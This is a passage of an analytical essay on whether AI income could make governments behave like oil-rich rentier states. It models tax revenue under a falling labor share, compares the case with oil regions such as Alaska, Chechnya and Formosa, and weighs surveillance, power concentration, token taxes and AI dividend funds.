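Suppose labor's share of national income falls from 60 percent to 20 percent while total income and all tax rates stay the same. Wages then drop by two thirds, and all other income doubles. Suppose also, for the table, that 70 percent of income tax comes from wages and that consumer spending and property values do not change.

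| Tax revenue, with today's total as 100 | US now | US after | OECD average now | OECD average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax on wages | 28.0 | 9.3 | 16.6 | 5.5 |
| Social security contributions | 23.5 | 7.8 | 25.5 | 8.5 |
| Income tax on other personal income | 12.0 | 24.0 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Company profits | 8.6 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 23.8 |
| Consumption | 16.6 | 16.6 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Property and other | 11.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
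| Total | 100 | 86 | 100 | 91 |

Wages would then supply 20 percent of US revenue instead of 51 percent, and profits and other nonwage income would supply 48 percent instead of 21 percent. That 48 percent is a larger share than Russia's national budget got from oil and gas in 2007, but a smaller share than Kuwait's or Oman's budget got.

These estimates of lost revenue are probably too low. Income tax takes a smaller share of low wages than of high ones, so its revenue would fall by more than two thirds. Company owners also tend to save more of their income than workers do. If consumption taxes brought in a quarter less, the total loss would be 18 percent in the United States and 17 percent in the average OECD country.

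However, AI that could do most work would probably also raise output. If total income doubled, the same tax rates would bring in about 70 percent more revenue in the United States than today, even though total wages would be a third lower. *Position* warns of fiscal crises, which are a real danger if AI replaces workers without adding much output, or if companies book their profits in low-tax countries. In a booming AI economy, a government would be richer than ever and, like an oil state, would need most of its people much less.

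None of this shows up in the tax figures yet. Tax revenue reached a record 34.1 percent of output across the OECD in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributes the rise to taxes on labor. In 2025, taxes took 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a typical single worker, close to a ten-year high, according to the Financial Times' *Taxes on wages hit decade high across OECD countries*. Governments are relying more on taxing wages even though, according to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026), labor income is under pressure from shrinking workforces and potentially from technology that replaces workers.

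### Income that need not run out

An oil state has some reason to educate its people for when the oil runs out. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government living on AI would have no such reason, because AI does not run out and keeps improving. Evidence from oil states supports them. States whose production peaked became more democratic afterward than the trend predicted, whereas AI income might never peak.

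Lasting income could make payments to citizens more secure, though. Argentina's oil provinces put most of their extra royalties toward debt but spent their transfers, which looked permanent, on running costs. A government that expects AI income to last may be more willing to promise a pension or a dividend. Lasting income therefore strengthens the prediction about political power more than the one about living standards.

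AI income could still shrink if AI became cheap. A government can fund itself from AI only if AI companies earn much more than their models cost to run. If many companies offer equally good models, competition will lower prices and most of the gains will go to customers. Brooks and Kurtz found that only easily extracted oil was associated with worse politics, so profit margins may matter more than how much work AI does. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects the leading American companies to pull further ahead, because computing power is getting more expensive and Chinese companies seem to be giving up on publishing their models. If he is right, the profits may be large enough to fund a government.

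### Soldiers, officials and informers

Oil money can pay soldiers and clerks but can't replace them. Kadyrov still needs thousands of Chechens to police Chechnya, and Russian regions have had to pay more and more for recruits. AI might replace soldiers and clerks, which is the strongest reason to think the regional evidence makes the future look better than it will be. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which production and military power no longer depend on population. In that scenario, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income.

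AI also makes surveillance cheaper. Etzioni's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy* summarizes Yuval Noah Harari's argument that watching everyone used to require armies of informants, and that AI removes the need for them. Suppose a government expects unrest that would cost it 100. It could prevent the unrest with welfare for 60 or policing for 80, so it chooses welfare. If AI cuts the cost of policing to 20, the government chooses policing instead. Real governments often do both. Eibl and Hertog found that repression rose after every kind of threat, even where welfare also improved, so cheap surveillance might reduce welfare without ending it.

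Soldiers may keep their leverage longer than clerks. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect a shortage of capable robots to delay changes in the physical world. AI companies also need land and electricity, and Leicht sees limited political tolerance for data centers in the United States. A town that can refuse a building permit has leverage that Yamal's reindeer herders never had over gas pipelines. But the Niger Delta's experience suggests that such leverage may benefit only the few people who hold it.

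### Countries with no AI income

American governments can tax American AI companies, but Leicht counts 193 other countries that have no developer of the most advanced AI to tax or regulate. He thinks Americans who fear joining a permanent underclass are among the best protected people, because they elect the government that controls the companies.

That government also influences who can use the technology. In April 2026, by Leicht's account, Anthropic first released its Claude Mythos 5 model to a group that included no firms or governments outside the United States. Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand access. Later the Trump administration used export controls in a dispute with the company, effectively cutting off worldwide access to another leading model, Claude Fable 5.

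In Colombia, places without oil had enough votes to change how the country shared its royalties. Kenyans and Brazilians can't vote in American elections, so they can't change how the United States shares its AI revenue in the same way. Their own governments could lose tax revenue as cheaper foreign AI drove down local wages and profits.

However, these governments would still depend on taxes from their residents' work, so they would not become rentier states and would have a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them. The more likely problem is a government that needs its people but can't afford to do much for them. Even that may overstate the harm, since Leicht expects countries outside the AI race to keep growing, but more slowly than the leaders.

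Leicht recommends that countries offer land, electricity or money for American data centers in return for guaranteed access to advanced AI. They could also specialize in things the AI industry can't do without, as the Netherlands does with the machines that make advanced chips. He admits that no such position lasts forever.

Hosting data centers could also create a small rentier state. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, points out that data centers use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people. If a poor country's government came to depend on fees from them while local wages fell, its people would be poor and would also lose their leverage as taxpayers.

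### What AI could do for citizens

Unlike oil, AI might help citizens find out what their government is doing. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that people could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* predicts that AI could make governments more effective and representatives more faithful to voters.

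The regional evidence gives this some support. People in Campos and Blora misjudged their governments' budgets, and a program that could read the accounts would have easily corrected them. In Mozambique, though, informing residents did no more than prevent extra theft by chiefs. Better information weakens the prediction of neglect where people can vote out officials who steal, but it helps much less where they can't.

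AI may also leave people less able to look after themselves. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson argues that motors replaced muscles and electric communication helped people use their minds, whereas AI replaces thinking. If employers pay less for human intelligence, people have less reason to invest in their education. He expects AI to take the office jobs that people can do remotely, the kind of work that helped create the literate middle class that may have spread democracy. Work that requires someone to be physically present would last longer, so *g*, the school's effect on taxable output, might shrink without disappearing.

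AI could also make public services much cheaper, which is a strong argument against the prediction of neglect, because even a fairly indifferent government might pay for services that cost it almost nothing. In the school example, a government builds when *t* × *g* + *p* ≥ *c*. If *g* falls to zero and the school costs 100, the political benefit *p*, from votes or threats, must be at least 100. If AI tutors and robot builders cut the cost to 10, a political benefit of 10 would be enough.

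In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and that people without power can't count on keeping their comforts. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities less affordable even as the economy grows. Low cost was not enough in Yamal, where the authorities stopped vaccinating reindeer although they could easily have afforded to continue. And if a ruler thinks educated people are dangerous, *p* is negative, so the ruler may not want to build even a free school.

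### Institutions that existed first

Many countries became oil producers before they had stable elections or honest courts, but AI is arriving in some countries that have had both for generations. This weakens the prediction, because oil windfalls seem to do little harm to established democracies. Drago and Laine accept this, and Norway is their main example.

But Norway never stopped taxing work. In 2023, personal income tax and social security contributions supplied 45 percent of its tax revenue and taxes on company profits supplied 29 percent, though the state also earns oil money that does not count as tax. Most Norwegian voters earned wages and paid tax on them throughout the oil boom, so Norway is weak evidence about a democracy in which few citizens earn much.

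Some old democracies may also be poorly prepared for a windfall. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that existing inequality of wealth and political influence will make AI's effects worse, and contrasts the present with the more equal United States of the 1950s and 1960s. Among American states, mining revenue was associated with more corruption only where officials were already corrupt.

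A national government also has no authority above it like the federal courts and prosecutors that restrained Louisiana and Alaska. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Stefan Torges of the research group Forethought estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. He assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government can stop it.

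Those numbers are mostly guesses, as Torges says, but the regional evidence supports his reasoning about governments. Residents of Chechnya and Rivers State had nobody to appeal to when the national government was part of the problem. The lack of a higher authority therefore strengthens the prediction, especially for countries whose courts already defer to their leaders.

Stronger local government might also protect citizens. Myerson expects AI to allow larger organizations with fewer people in charge, and wants countries to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions. Evidence from Argentina gives this some support, since transfers helped ruling parties less where mayors controlled more of the money. Giving power to governors alone would be a mistake, since Formosa is itself a local government. Dividing money among several elected officials seems safer.

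### Private owners and slow change

Private companies own most advanced AI, while governments own most of the world's oil. Ross traces oil's harm to democracy to the nationalizations of the 1970s. If he is right, AI companies that keep most of their profits pose a different danger from the one Drago and Laine emphasize. Politicians who depend on a few companies for taxes and donations have to please them, whereas a ruler with state-owned oil needs hardly anyone.

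Krugman thinks this is already happening in the United States. He argues that spending on AI is crowding out investment in housing and factories, which would employ more people. He doubts this will cause mass unemployment, but he expects wages to grow more slowly and perhaps fall in real terms. More income would go to owners of capital, above all to a small, very wealthy class with growing political influence.

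If labor's share fell only from 60 to 50 percent, U.S. revenue in the tax example would fall by about 3 percent, and wages would still supply 44 percent of the total. The government would still depend on its workers, so the comparison with Formosa would be far-fetched. But the rich could gain influence long before that dependence ended. Alaska legislators depended on voters, yet they took bribes from VECO while deciding how to tax oil. Standard Oil laid off workers and forced Huey Long to give up most of his refining tax. AI companies have few workers to lay off, but they can threaten to move their profits abroad.

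A sudden break is also less likely if organizations take years to change how they work. Much of governing involves open-ended questions whose answers no one can check, so officials may be slow to hand them to machines. Countries would then have time to reform their institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues already assume gradual change. In their account, companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, so people give up decisions one at a time without choosing to give up control. Individuals and firms also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. The regional evidence suggests that slow change can do lasting damage. One party has governed Formosa since 1983, and Alaska followed its dividend formula for 34 years before politicians abandoned it. Slow change helps mainly if people use the time to make better rules while most voters are still workers and taxpayers.

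### Taxes, funds and dividends

*Position* proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process. A 10 percent tax, for example, would raise ten cents on each dollar spent on tokens. Only sales to final consumers would be taxed, so a company that used AI to make something else would pay nothing. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts and report the tax owed.

This would suit countries without AI companies, because each country would tax the AI its residents use. *Position* acknowledges the objection that AI superpowers could veto the tax. The objection is serious, because a government that can cut off access to AI could demand low taxes in exchange for restoring it.

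The tax would also be unlikely to raise enough. The 14 percent loss of US revenue in the example equals about 3.5 percent of national output. A 10 percent token tax would replace that revenue only if consumers spent 35 percent of output on tokens, equal to half of all consumer spending today. A tax of about 5 percent on everything consumers buy would raise the same amount. Every OECD country except the United States already collects a value-added tax, which works roughly this way.

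Neither tax gives a government much financial reason to care for people without incomes. If it pays an unemployed resident 100 and taxes the spending at 5 percent, it gets 5 back and has to justify the other 95 on political grounds. Shoppers also hardly notice a tax included in the price, so neither tax would do much to make them demand more of the government.

A public AI fund could instead own shares in AI companies and pay residents a dividend, as Alaska's fund does with its investments. The fund would have to be enormous to provide more than a supplement. If it paid out 5 percent of its value each year, it would need about 6.8 trillion dollars to give 340 million Americans 1,000 dollars each, and 136 trillion to give them 20,000 dollars each. It would also give the government the kind of income that Ross blames for strengthening autocrats after the oil nationalizations, so the rules on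 who can spend the money are crucial.

Some payments lasted because the government feared the recipients, as with the Niger Delta's amnesty. Others lasted because general rules entitled nearly everyone who qualified to them, as with Chechnya's pensions. Alaska's dividend has lasted because most voters receive it. But Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal and not the dividend, so legislators can cut the payments without spending the principal. An AI dividend would be safer if the constitution protected the principal, set the dividend formula, and required payment before the yearly budget.

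Drago and Laine object that a country that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals. This is a good argument against taxing far more heavily than other countries do, but a weaker one against a modest dividend. Carvalho's objection that elites would have no reason to support a basic income applies mainly after machines have replaced most workers. Today's voters can still demand one, just as Alaskans created their fund before the pipeline opened.

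### Predictions and signs to watch

The regions support several predictions, each of which depends on what happens to labor and on who holds power:

- If labor keeps around half of national income, governments will still need workers. The influence of wealthy owners is then a more immediate worry than neglect by a government that no longer needs anyone.
- If labor's share falls toward 20 percent in a country with fair elections, pensions and cash payments will probably continue. Legislators will tend to shrink them whenever other spending is more urgent, and schools may lose support as they bring in less future tax revenue. Incumbents will probably become harder to defeat where the new money pays for many public jobs.
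- If the same thing happens under an autocrat, people will get services mainly if the ruler fears an organized movement. Cheap surveillance would make that fear rarer.
- If a country has no AI income, its government will still depend on its people but may have little to spend on them.
- If AI replaces most soldiers and police, none of the regions provides a precedent, and governments could treat people much worse than most of these regions did.

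Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes. The OECD average was 11.9 percent in 2023. Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century* reports a worldwide figure of 17.8 percent, up from 12.4 percent in 2000. But the share was already 21.5 percent in Ireland and 32.4 percent in Colombia for reasons that had little to do with AI, so a rapid rise in one country, together with falling revenue from taxes on wages, would be a better sign than a high level. The rise may also show up late, since the latest OECD averages by type of tax in *Tax revenue context* are for 2023. Monthly payroll tax receipts would show a change much sooner.

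Some signs would appear in law before they appeared in tax data. A government that abolished income tax for most residents because AI companies paid enough in tax would be repeating what Alaska did in 1980. Letting officials set a dividend each year, or withhold it from critics, would make recipients more dependent on politicians than a fixed formula would. Outside the United States, the conditions on access to American models will matter as much as any domestic law.

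Police and army payrolls are also worth tracking, because a country that spends more on security every year while employing fewer police and soldiers will have fewer people who could refuse an order.
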